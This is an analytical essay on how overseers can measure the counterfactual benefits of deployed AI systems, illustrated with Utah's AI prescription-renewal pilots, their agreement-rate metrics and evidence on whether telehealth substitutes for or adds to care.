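# Measuring the Counterfactual Benefits of a Deployed AI System in Risk-Benefit Oversight

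## What a counterfactual benefit is

Risk-benefit oversight allows a product or service to operate only if its benefits outweigh its harms. Drug regulators have worked this way for decades, and some governments now apply the same test to AI systems already in use. Utah, for example, lets companies pilot AI systems that handle prescriptions and asks them to report the benefits. The overseer, the body that decides whether such a system may start, continue or expand, then has to weigh those benefits against the risks. To do this, it needs to know the counterfactual benefit, which is the difference between what happened with the AI system and what would have happened to the same people without it.

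Overseers need to know how large a benefit is, as well as whether it exists. Suppose an AI service that renews prescriptions causes two serious medication errors in every 10,000 renewals. Most overseers would probably let it continue if it also prevented twenty hospital admissions in those 10,000 renewals, but not if it prevented only one. The service prevents hospital admissions in both cases, so knowing only that it does so doesn't help them decide. Drug regulators have long recognised this. The FDA's guidance *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) lists whether a treatment has an effect and how large that effect is as the two central questions for licensing. It defines the effect by comparison with what would have happened to the same people under an alternative treatment.

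### Two outcomes, of which one is visible

The standard notation gives each person two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the system and Y(0) without it. The system's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this effect, because each patient either used the service or did not, so only one of the two outcomes is seen. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) called this the fundamental problem of causal inference and described two ways around it.

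One way to fill in the missing outcome is to assume that it equals one already observed. In Holland's example, someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on feels sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment earlier. They would not be so sure if the light had been flickering beforehand. Before-and-after comparisons rest on the same kind of assumption. A clinic that reports shorter waits since it switched on an AI system is using last year's waits in place of this year's Y(0). Last year's waits are a poor substitute if the clinic also hired two nurses in the meantime.

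The other way gives up on individuals and estimates an average over a population:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E stands for the average. The right-hand side is useful because we can estimate its two averages from different people, the first from people who had the system and the second from people who did not. This works only if the people who did not have the system are a fair guide to what would have happened without it to the people who did. Random assignment is the surest way to arrange that.

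An invented example shows how far the raw outcome among users can lie from the effect on them. Take 100 people who use an AI renewal service, and count how many receive their next supply of medicine before the old one runs out. Imagine that, for once, both potential outcomes are visible:

| Does the patient get the medicine on time? | Users |
|---|---|
| Yes, with or without the service | 78 |
| Only with the service | 12 |
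| Only without the service | 4 |
| No, with or without the service | 6 |

The developer sees that 90 of its 100 users got their medicine on time (78 + 12) and can truthfully report a 90% success rate. Without the service, 82 of the same people would have got it on time (78 + 4), so the effect on users is 8 percentage points. The 90% figure alone hardly narrows down the effect. It would be the same if the service had helped all 90, or if all 100 would have got their medicine on time without it and the service had made things worse for ten. The developer also can't find the effect by comparing users with non-users. If 70% of non-users got their medicine on time, the service would appear to add 20 points, but people choose whether to use it, and those who do may already be better organised.

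The table also includes four people whom the service left worse off, perhaps because it turned down a renewal that their own clinic would have granted. The average effect could be 8 points with four such people or with none, so an overseer who cares about who bears the harm needs results for separate groups as well as the average.

### From a vague claim to an estimand

The claim "the system improves access" is too vague to check. A study can produce a very precise estimate for a question this vague, but the estimate will be of little use for a decision. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of much medical research. It recommends first defining the estimand, which is the exact quantity the study sets out to estimate. The definition should include at least a population, the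 courses of action being compared and an outcome, with the timing of each. The paper recommends writing it as the protocol of the randomized trial that would answer the question, even if nobody can run that trial.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of standards for experiments on what AI does for the people who use it, offers a fill-in sentence for the same purpose. Applied to the renewal service, it turns "improves access" into something like this:

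> Among adults in the state whose blood-pressure prescription runs out between January and June, offering the AI renewal service on top of usual care, compared with usual care alone, raises by X percentage points the share who have their next supply in hand on the day the old one ends.

The answer may change if any part of the question changes. The figure could be several times larger among people with no regular doctor. If the outcome were "renewals issued", the figure would include the 78 people in the table who would have had their medicine anyway. A follow-up of one renewal cycle would miss patients who gradually stop seeing their doctor over two years.

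The description of the system has to be just as specific, including what happens when it declines to act. Hernán and colleagues give the example of a diabetes drug that patients should stop taking if they suffer serious side effects. A patient who stops for that reason has still followed the treatment strategy, unlike one who stops because they dislike the doctor. Likewise, if the AI service is designed to refer some patients to a human clinician, those patients still count as its patients. A developer that drops them from its figures is estimating the effect of a hypothetical service that handles only easy cases.

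Loose claims about benefits most often omit the comparator, the alternative against which the system is judged. Holland insisted that the effect of one cause is always relative to another, so a benefit without a comparator has no defined size. The comparator for an AI system takes some effort to specify. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run experiments on AI assistance and found that some gave the comparison group only basic internet search while others gave it access to human experts. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so a study of the assistant measures what it adds to autocomplete. For the same reason, Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), written for the UK government, advises evaluators to document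 precisely what "business as usual" consists of before the AI system is introduced.

A well-run experiment can still have a comparator that doesn't fit the overseer's decision. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial, offered to 5,960 American adults, of a chatbot that helps patients prepare for a medical appointment. Users were more likely to report feeling prepared than people in the control group, who had a chatbot with minimal instructions. The result helps show whether the more elaborate design is worth having. An overseer deciding whether to allow such tools at all would need to know whether patients are better prepared than they would be with no chatbot, which this comparison doesn't show.

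The service's benefit can also be measured against alternatives other than usual care. If a state could get the same result by letting pharmacists extend routine prescriptions, the service's benefit over that cheaper remedy may be close to zero even though its benefit over current practice is large. Both figures would be correct, and which one matters depends on which alternatives the overseer has the power to bring about.

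Evaluators should settle all this before the data come in. In its guidance, the FDA asks sponsors to start from the question and let it determine what data to collect. Otherwise, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns, analysts can look at several possible effects and report the most flattering one.

### The effect on users and the effect of offering the system

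A reported benefit can change severalfold, with no change in the facts, depending on whether it is the effect of offering an AI system or the effect on its users. The effect of offering the system is an average over everyone who was offered it, including those who ignored it, while the effect on users is an average over only those who took it up.

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides both figures from a single experiment. At a large public hospital in China's Sichuan province, the researchers randomly chose which patients would get a link to a medical chatbot after booking an outpatient appointment. Patients opened the chatbot before 998 (17.1%) of the 5,828 visits for which they got a link. The researchers then compared what doctors did for patients who got a link and those who didn't.

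| Change in the share of visits with … | Among everyone offered the chatbot | Among those who used it |
|---|---|---|
| any prescription (87% without the offer) | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| diagnostic testing (23% without the offer) | +2.7 points | +16 points |

The columns are linked by simple arithmetic. If the offer changes nothing for people who ignore it, and nobody gets the chatbot without an offer, then

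effect of offering = share who use the system × effect on users

and 0.171 × 27 gives 4.6. Both numbers describe the same 270 or so visits that ended without a prescription because of the chatbot, spread over 5,828 visits in one case and 998 in the other. The trouble starts when somebody multiplies the wrong pair. Applying the 27 points to everyone who had an offer would yield nearly 1,600 such visits, about six times too many.

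An overseer deciding whether to allow a system, or keep allowing it, mostly needs the effect of offering it, since that is what the decision will bring about at the current level of uptake. People sometimes call this figure diluted or "biased towards the null" because non-users lower it. Hernán and colleagues reject the second description because the figure correctly measures what the offer does. The effect on users shows whether the system helps the people who rely on it, which is what a patient deciding whether to try it would want to know. It also roughly indicates what might happen if uptake grew, but only if new users resemble existing ones. In the Chinese hospital, users were younger than the patients who ignored the offer, and more often male, employed and on a first visit.

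An overseer considering whether to make the AI route the default would need a third figure, the effect the system would have if everybody used it, and would have to make further assumptions to estimate it. Whichever average the overseer uses, the harms should be counted over the same people as the benefits, because comparing a benefit per user with a harm per person offered the system will make almost any little-used system look good.

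The hospital experiment also shows that a well-measured effect is not necessarily a benefit. Chen and colleagues are fairly confident that the chatbot led to fewer prescriptions and more tests. They decline to say whether patients were better off, since patients may have needed some of the drugs that weren't prescribed, and some of the extra tests may have been unnecessary. To call a change a benefit, an overseer needs to measure an outcome where more, or less, is clearly better.

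### Why accuracy is a different quantity

Developers often have a lot of evidence about their systems' accuracy, from benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with known answers) or from checks against a doctor's judgement, but this doesn't show that the systems benefit patients. A benchmark score compares the system's output with an answer key. It doesn't measure patients' outcomes with the system, Y(1), or without it, Y(0).

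*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which language models that did well on their own did not improve people's results. The 1,298 UK participants worked through written medical scenarios as if they were at home with the symptoms. They named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose a course of action, from self-care to an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, while the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants using a model, and the groups chose the right course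 of action about equally often.

Some accuracy was lost during the conversations, where the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the opening message was incomplete. More accuracy was lost afterwards, because participants often left the correct suggestion out of their final answer. Scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models, and tests with simulated patients predicted the results only weakly.

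These models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all far behind the models of late 2026, and newer systems may well be better at drawing out a missing symptom. The participants were also acting out an illness rather than having one. The study is therefore not a reliable estimate of the size of the gap for a current product. Common tests would not show whether the gap has closed. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (2026) found that every benchmark it reviewed with reusable settings was single-turn, so the model answers once and never has to ask for missing information.

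Even with perfect communication, measuring a system's benefit requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. A system that is right 96% of the time doesn't improve the quality of decisions if clinicians would also have been right 96% of the time about the same patients. Where the alternative is no care, a system that is right 80% of the time might do a lot of good, depending on how much harm its mistakes cause. Accuracy still matters a great deal for assessing risk. Frontier Economics calls technical testing crucial for showing that a system is safe and effective, but treats evaluating its impact as separate work.

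The same goes for the agreement rate, the share of the system's decisions that a human reviewer endorses. If doctors endorse 99% of an AI service's renewals, that is reassuring about safety, but it also suggests that the doctors would have made nearly all the same decisions themselves. Any benefit would then have to come from something else, such as patients getting decisions sooner, at lower cost, or when they would otherwise have seen no doctor.

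## How benefit claims reach an overseer: Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it a regulatory sandbox to run, a programme that relaxes specified rules for a named company for a limited time, under supervision. Under the Utah Code, the state can make an agreement that lets a company use AI in a way the law would otherwise prevent, on terms that include safeguards and reporting. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main reason for these agreements is to gather evidence on whether a rule should change. The benefits a company reports can therefore affect state law as well as the company's permission to continue.

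Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, runs the first prescribing pilot. Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to ask its AI system to renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines, such as blood-pressure drugs and antidepressants. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. It then either approves the renewal or passes the patient to one of the company's doctors. It can't change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance.

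### Where the state asks about benefits

In *Regulatory Relief Process*, its guide for healthcare applicants, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks companies about benefits at the start of a pilot and again near the end. A company first submits a proposal of two to ten pages that must describe the potential benefits for people in Utah. It then writes an extended proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages, which the office and a panel of outside reviewers use for a risk-benefit analysis. The guide lists four kinds of risk for the analysis to cover (clinical, technical, privacy and inequity) but no kinds of benefit. After a product demonstration and negotiation, the parties sign an agreement and the service can start.

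Any benefits described at this stage are forecasts because the service hasn't launched, so evidence has to come from later reports. Each month the company sends the office data on performance, safety, adverse events and any other indicators named in its agreement, and the two sides meet to discuss risks and benefits. Each quarter the office also expects a public report, which doesn't have to mention benefits but has to give the pilot's current phase, the results that justified any move to a new phase, and how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI compared with how often they disagree with each other.

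The company does not have to report benefits until the annual report, due by the end of the eleventh month. The guide's examples of benefits include increased access, service to underserved populations, better adherence to prescribed medication, less overtesting and fewer emergency visits. The company can use the same report to ask for an extension of the pilot or a change in the law. The company itself therefore writes the fullest account of the benefits when it has the most to gain from a favourable one.

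Most of the benefits on the list are comparisons, such as increased access, less overtesting and fewer emergency visits, but the guide doesn't specify a comparator for any of them. A company could compare its users with the state average, with the same users a year earlier, or with what users say they would otherwise have done. The guide would allow all of these comparisons, though they could give very different answers.

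### What the Doctronic agreement measures

The state's website lists the 12-month contract with Doctronic as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), although the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. Every month, Doctronic must report how many renewal requests its system accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and the resulting agreement rates. It must also report complaints and any adverse health outcomes it learns of.

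The monthly reports should also include "impact analyses", which the agreement doesn't define. The office can demand any other relevant information, including evidence of benefit, but the agreement doesn't commit the company to producing any particular evidence. Even the final report, due within 30 days of the end of the pilot, need only describe how the service was deployed and used, including harms, legal action and complaints.

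More detail is in Schedule B, an attachment containing Doctronic's own proposal. It opens with the case for the service: most Utah counties are short of primary care doctors, renewals take up a lot of clinicians' time, and patients who run out of medicine get sicker. The proposal then sets out three phases:

- In Phase One, which covers the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
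- In Phase Two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
- In Phase Three, doctors review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

The measures for Phase One are the share of requests the AI approves, the agreement rate, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy's computer. Phase Two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human doctor. Measures of benefit first appear in Phase Three, and they are few compared with the benefits the company and the state had claimed. The claimed benefits in the table come from the proposal and the launch announcement, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

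| Benefit put forward | Measure in Schedule B |
|---|---|
| Faster renewals | Time from the patient's request to transmission to the pharmacy (Phase Three) |
| Patient satisfaction | Survey on whether customers would recommend the service (Phase Three) |
| Better adherence | None |
| Fewer hospital visits | None, apart from a yearly review of unspecified "clinical outcomes" |
| Less work for doctors | None |
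| Lower health spending | None |

Schedule B doesn't provide for a comparison group of patients, even for the two benefits it measures. Its benchmark is how doctors make decisions, and its stated aim is to show that the system is clinically equivalent to ordinary care. That is a sensible aim for a safety test, but passing would show only that the system makes much the same decisions as a doctor. It wouldn't show that patients are better off, which was the argument for the pilot.

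The announcement was more ambitious than the contract. According to the Department of Commerce, the pilot was already tracking adherence, access, workflow and costs in January 2026. About three months later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status update on its page for the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it and the company had agreed to focus on core safety measures first and add economic and public health outcomes later. The office wrote that it "does not yet have robust evidence on benefits", because most outcome measures were scheduled for later phases. It did have anecdotal feedback that people valued the round-the-clock service, the choice of languages and the immediate response, and that some pharmacists found the service convenient.

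The office deserves credit for saying this openly. Putting safety first is also reasonable, since nobody wants to run a long study of benefits on a system that turns out to be dangerous. But the pilot moves from phase to phase on safety measures alone, so the system could begin renewing prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval before anyone has measured whether it helps.

### The first five months

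The state released results from the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the main percentages, which are easier to follow when applied to 1,000 requests:

| What happened to the request | Reported share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of all requests | 720 |
| – first doctor agreed | 91% of recommended renewals | 655 |
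| – first or second doctor agreed | 97% of recommended renewals | 698 |
| AI escalated the request to a doctor | 28% of all requests | 280 |
| – doctor agreed with the escalation | 69% of escalations | 193 |
| – doctor found it overly cautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

The figure of 1,000 is only an illustration. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases, and neither does other coverage of the results. That number matters a good deal for judging safety. If there had been 250 requests, for example, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals. Even if none of those had contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly have been as high as one in 60.

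The rise from 91% to 97% also needs care, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first doctor wanted more information before renewing. A renewal counted as appropriate if either doctor approved it, so the second review could only raise the figure. If a second doctor had also read the 655 renewals that the first one approved, and had wanted more information in 5% of them, the share of renewals endorsed by every doctor who read them would have been about 86%. The second review does show that doctors often disagree about renewals, but the 91% is still the better estimate of how often a doctor would have signed off on the AI's recommendation.

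All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, which is a reason to want an outside check, although they evidently didn't approve everything and marked nearly a third of the escalations as unnecessary. The office welcomed this caution in a new system but noted that less of it would eventually improve access, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Unnecessary escalations inconvenience patients. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), which reproduces part of the state's data sheet, reports that an escalated patient got a telehealth appointment with a human. On these figures, almost 9% of all requests led to an appointment that the reviewing doctor thought unnecessary.

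### Why an agreement rate is not a benefit

Marginal Revolution said the results look "very reasonable", and as early safety evidence they do. But they contain no information about benefit, because nobody recorded what would have happened to these patients without the service.

The table shows 720 recommended renewals. If the patients' own clinics would have renewed 690 of these prescriptions before the old supply ran out, the service could have prevented at most 30 gaps in treatment. If the clinics would have renewed only 500, it could have prevented up to 220. The company would report a 72% approval rate and a 91% agreement rate in both cases. The reviewing doctor sees the patient's answers and decides whether renewal is appropriate, but has no reason to ask whether the patient already had a clinic appointment.

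The agreement rate can rise while the benefit falls. A company could raise its rate by having the system recommend renewal only in the simplest cases and escalate everything else. Doctors would agree with nearly all its recommendations, but fewer patients would get a quick renewal, and those who did could often have gotten one easily from their own clinic. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Doing so might well increase the benefit but would probably lower the agreement rate.

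The agreement rate also counts every departure from the reviewer's judgement against the system, including any that are improvements. If doctors habitually renew a drug that some patients no longer need, a system that questions those renewals will look overly cautious. Utah's public reports are supposed to compare the AI's disagreements with doctors' disagreements among themselves, which makes the safety test fairer. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the office's presentation to the state's Medical Licensing Board, reported that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's system as often as with each other. This is about as good as an agreement rate can get, but it doesn't show whether patients gained anything.

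Matt Pavelle, the other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", with many patients returning almost at once to renew a second or third prescription. This suggests that people find the service convenient, but it doesn't establish a counterfactual benefit. The same pattern would appear if patients with several prescriptions had simply moved all their renewals to the service from another provider.

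The Phase One data are also limited because a doctor approved every renewal, so patients were getting an AI interview followed by a doctor's decision. Doctors could already renew prescriptions remotely, and Doctronic already sold video visits for $39. The state's waiver adds permission, in the later phases, to send a renewal to the pharmacy before a doctor has seen it. To judge the waiver, the office would want to compare that arrangement with the same AI service plus a doctor's approval. If the approval takes ten minutes, removing it may save the company a lot of money but save the patient almost nothing. The company's savings could benefit patients if they led to lower prices or to a service that would not otherwise exist, but someone would have to show that they did.

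### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, wrote to the office on 20 April to recommend suspending the pilot immediately. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the service was live. It also argued that a renewal gives the doctor a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Without that reassessment, the Board warned, patients may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years.

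The state replied the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) declined to suspend the pilot, saying that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal. It added that the AI has to ask about side effects, interactions and effectiveness, that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals, and that the office could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The state also invited the Board to examine the pilot's agreement rates and escalation figures with it.

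Those data could not have settled the dispute, which was largely about how prescriptions are renewed without the service. The Board assumed that patients who don't use the service get a proper reassessment, while Doctronic assumed in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If the Board is right, the service could do harm by removing a useful check, but if Doctronic is right, an AI that asks eight sets of questions may be more thorough than what it replaces. Each is probably right about some patients. A sample of ordinary renewals in Utah could show how many involved a reassessment and how many led to a change in treatment, but neither letter gives such figures. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), issued in May, addresses part of the question by considering what information clinicians ordinarily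 have when they renew a prescription.

The state's reason for refusing suspension also applied only to Phase One, when a doctor reviews every renewal. That review limits the risk only while it lasts, and the pilot is meant to phase it out. The American College of Physicians (ACP) focused on that transition, urging the Board to oppose autonomous renewals until clear, independently validated evidence showed that they were safe, effective and equitable.

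### Outside review and the later pilots

The original agreement did not provide for an independent evaluation. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, had already criticised other aspects of it in March, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). TechTarget reports that she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients. She also warned of "scope creep", where a vendor significantly changes a system after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Such changes can also undermine evidence of benefit, because an estimate applies to the version of the service studied and may no longer hold once the company has added new drugs or made the system less cautious.

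The state has since responded to several of the criticisms. It began an independent review of the Doctronic data and formed a working group with the Board, and its presentation to the Board listed third-party validation of the reported data among the changes to the pilot. Mello is on the state's list of healthcare AI advisers. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state announced outside evaluators and new pilots. Third-party evaluators approved by the office will vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds, which should help with the roughly 40 proposals the office said were waiting. The state also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*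 (2026).

These improvements mainly strengthen the evidence on safety. The office describes the outside auditors' job as reviewing records of the AI's decisions and stress-testing its safeguards. An independent doctor who rereads Doctronic's cases can correct the agreement rate if the company's own doctors inflated it. To estimate a benefit, the evaluators would also need data on people who didn't use the service, or some other way to establish what would have happened without it.

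The later pilots rely on agreement rates even more explicitly. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with it in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement sets no numerical threshold, and its 91% agreement rate would fall well short of Legion's thresholds if the two companies count agreement in the same way. On benefits, the fact sheet cites up to 500,000 residents without adequate access to mental health care and states as fact that faster renewals prevent deterioration. But Legion can only renew existing prescriptions. Many of those residents may never have had one, so the figure is a poor guide to how many could gain from the service directly.

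Three more pilots followed in October. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) notes that they could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise programmes for women. Neither had started by 8 October, when *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) described the third, run by Nolla Health. Nolla's system goes further than Doctronic's by issuing first prescriptions, for creams and other topical acne treatments. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, doctors review prescriptions daily after the system issues them. After that, they check a weekly sample.

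Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, said the aim was to help people "get care they otherwise would not receive". This counterfactual benefit is plausible, since many people with mild acne never see a dermatologist. As evidence, the company reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's treatment recommendations. To support Wenus's claim, Nolla would need to know how many of its patients would otherwise have gone untreated, and how many would have seen a doctor or bought something suitable at a pharmacy. The office's published standard for moving such a pilot beyond its first stage is at least 95% agreement with no missed safety stops, and Nolla reported a higher agreement rate from the outset.

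### The decision on extending Doctronic's pilot

Doctronic's 12 months ended in late October 2026. Under the agreement, the company had to request any extension at least 30 days earlier, by late September. According to the office's published FAQ, the pilot does not renew automatically; the office must decide whether to continue it and can grant up to two extensions of 12 months each. By early December, there appeared to be no public announcement of whether the office had extended the pilot, or on what evidence.

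Because of the timetable, the office was unlikely to have good evidence of benefit when the decision came due. ABC News reported in early July, six months after the launch, that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, although the company expected to automate renewals soon. Meanwhile, the office had lengthened Phase One. Originally the system could advance after its first 250 cases, but under the revised terms each group of medicines advances separately, after the system has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. This precaution is sensible because a system that handles allergy tablets well might still mishandle blood thinners. But it also delays Phase Three, which contains the agreement's few measures of benefit, and the deadline for the extension decision has not changed. The office could reasonably extend the pilot to collect those measures, but it would need to add a comparison group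 to learn from them what the service had changed.

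## Measuring improved access

Better access is central to the case for Utah's pilots. Zachary Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, named access and rural needs among its priorities in an interview for Managed Healthcare Executive's *Access, rural healthcare and work retention are priorities* (2026). But people use the word "access" for at least four different things:

- availability, which is whether people can get care when they want it
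- speed, which is how long they wait for it
- use, which is how much care they receive
- need met, which is how much of the care they needed reached them in time to help.

A service can improve some of these without improving the others. One that answers at three in the morning makes care more available even if nobody uses it then. Use can rise because patients who were going without care now get it, or because people get care they don't need. Need met is the closest of the four to what an overseer cares about, but it is also the hardest to measure, because someone has to judge both whether patients needed the care and whether they would have got it anyway.

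### One thousand renewals

Suppose an AI service renews 1,000 prescriptions, and an evaluator somehow knows what would have happened to each patient without it. In 600 cases, the patient's own clinic would have renewed the prescription before the old supply ran out. In 250, the renewal would have come late, and in 100 it would never have come. The service should not have renewed the other 50, perhaps because the drug was no longer safe for the patient. Assume for now that the clinic would have noticed the problem and refused.

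| Measure of access | Renewals that count |
|---|---|
| Renewals issued | 1,000 |
| Renewals issued to patients who needed them | 950 |
| Needed renewals that would otherwise have come late or never | 350 |
| Renewals that would not otherwise have happened | 150 |
| Needed renewals that would not otherwise have happened | 100 |

Every figure in the table is correct, but the largest is ten times the smallest. The figure of 150 is perhaps the easiest to misread, because an analyst with only billing records would see 150 extra renewals and might count them all as new access, although a third were mistakes.

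Counting renewals also doesn't show how much each patient gained. If the 250 late renewals would have arrived six days late on average, the service prevented up to 1,500 days without medicine. If each of the 100 patients who would have gone without received a 90-day supply, it prevented another 9,000. The smaller group then accounts for six-sevenths of the benefit, so an evaluator with a limited budget should focus on finding out how large that group is. The evaluator also needs to set a time limit for "never", since many people who let a prescription lapse eventually go back to their doctor.

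Whether the service caused the 50 unsuitable renewals depends on how carefully clinics reassess patients, which the Utah Medical Licensing Board and Doctronic dispute. If clinics would have refused these renewals, the service caused 50 mistakes. If clinics would have approved them without reassessing the patients, the service changed nothing for these patients, and the number of extra renewals falls from 150 to 100.

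Doctronic proposed that the AI would both reduce clinicians' workload and expand access, but no single renewal in the example does both. Of the renewals, 850 replace ones that clinics would have issued, which saves the clinics some work but adds no care, although patients may get their renewals sooner. Only 100 provide needed care that patients would otherwise have missed, and these save the clinics no work. Clinics might use the time they save to see more patients, which would improve access, but that gain would appear in the clinics' appointment records and not in the company's data.

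### Whether virtual care replaces visits or adds to them

The best-known estimate of how much virtual care is additional comes from Ashwood, Mehrotra and colleagues (2017), in *Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth May Increase Access To Care But Does Not Decrease Spending*. They used insurance claims from 2011 to 2013 for more than 300,000 patients, some of whom could consult a doctor by phone or video through the company Teladoc. For respiratory illnesses such as colds and sinus infections, they estimated that 12% of telehealth visits replaced a visit to another provider and 88% were visits that would not otherwise have happened. Yearly spending on these illnesses rose by $45 per telehealth user.

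Teladoc's figures were nearly the reverse. Its chief executive told Comstock, in *Why the utilization conversation in telemedicine is bigger than dollars and cents*, that the company asked every patient what they would have done without the service. In the same group of patients, 87% said they would have sought care elsewhere, leaving 13% of visits as additional.

Whether the service saves money depends on which of these figures is used. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Health Affairs* (2017), a news report on the research, a telehealth visit cost about half as much as an office visit and less than 5% as much as an emergency visit. If the prices were $50, $100 and $1,000, 100 telehealth visits would cost $5,000. If they replaced 12 office visits, they would save $1,200, so total spending would rise by $3,800. If they replaced 87, spending would fall by $3,700. Replacing five emergency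 visits would also cover the $5,000, but telehealth may not replace even that many. *Emergency Department Utilization by Veterans for Low-Acuity Conditions After Virtual Care Expansion*, a study of American veterans, found no significant change in emergency visits for minor conditions at facilities that expanded virtual care.

Ashwood and colleagues have the stronger evidence because they observed what patients did. If telehealth had mostly replaced office visits, users' office visits should have fallen sharply, but they barely fell. Teladoc surveyed people about a decision they never faced, and someone who has just sought care is likely to say they would have sought it elsewhere. Surveying them at the time of the visit should limit errors of memory but doesn't solve this problem. The claims study has a weakness too. People may turn to telehealth in a year when they are ill more often, which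 would make some visits look additional when they weren't. The 88% figure could therefore be too high, but only a very large error would bring it down to 13%.

More recent studies find less additional care. *Telemedicine Adoption, US Ambulatory Visits, and Total Medical Spending, 2019-2023* (Mafi, Vangala and colleagues, 2026) followed 3.04 million insured American adults and compared the regions that took up telemedicine most and least during the pandemic. In 2020, telemedicine made up 40.7% of visits in the top fifth of regions and 2.5% in the bottom fifth. Total visits afterwards were 2.4% lower in the high-uptake regions than the comparison predicted, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1% lower to 3.6% higher. This is good evidence against a large increase in visits, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

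The two results are compatible. If direct-to-consumer services supplied 2% of all visits and 88% of those were additional, total visits would rise by less than 2%, well within the interval. Mafi and colleagues also counted every kind of telemedicine, including ordinary appointments that clinics moved to video, which may well replace in-person visits more often than direct-to-consumer services do. *Use telehealth as needed*, a study of Medicare patients in one care system, found that patients and doctors treated telehealth and in-person visits as substitutes. By contrast, *Short- and intermediate-term impact of DTC telemedicine consultations on subsequent healthcare consumption* found that users of direct-to-consumer services in Stockholm increased their use of care more than matched patients who had seen a doctor in person.

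Limited capacity may explain part of this. *The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase* found that total visits were stable or fell slightly in American specialties that adopted more telehealth. One possible reason it gives is that most clinicians work to fixed schedules. A doctor with 20 slots a day sees 20 patients, whether in person or by video. Contacts that don't need a slot can grow much faster. *Contacts with Patients in Croatian Family Medicine Practices* reports that total contacts rose 2.7-fold between 2019 and 2025. In-person examinations also rose, and by 2025 about a fifth of contacts were by email. The study had no comparison group and the period includes the pandemic, so it can't establish how much of the growth remote contact caused.

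Direct-to-consumer telehealth is a better guide to an AI service's effects than video visits with a patient's own doctor, because an AI service has no appointment slots to fill. But the 88% figure is a poor estimate for prescription renewals. Most colds get better without a doctor, so many people with a cold would have stayed at home without telehealth. Patients on blood-pressure medicine eventually need a new prescription, and most would presumably get one somewhere. The share of renewals that are additional is therefore probably much lower, but Utah has no estimate of it.

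### Other ways to get the same access

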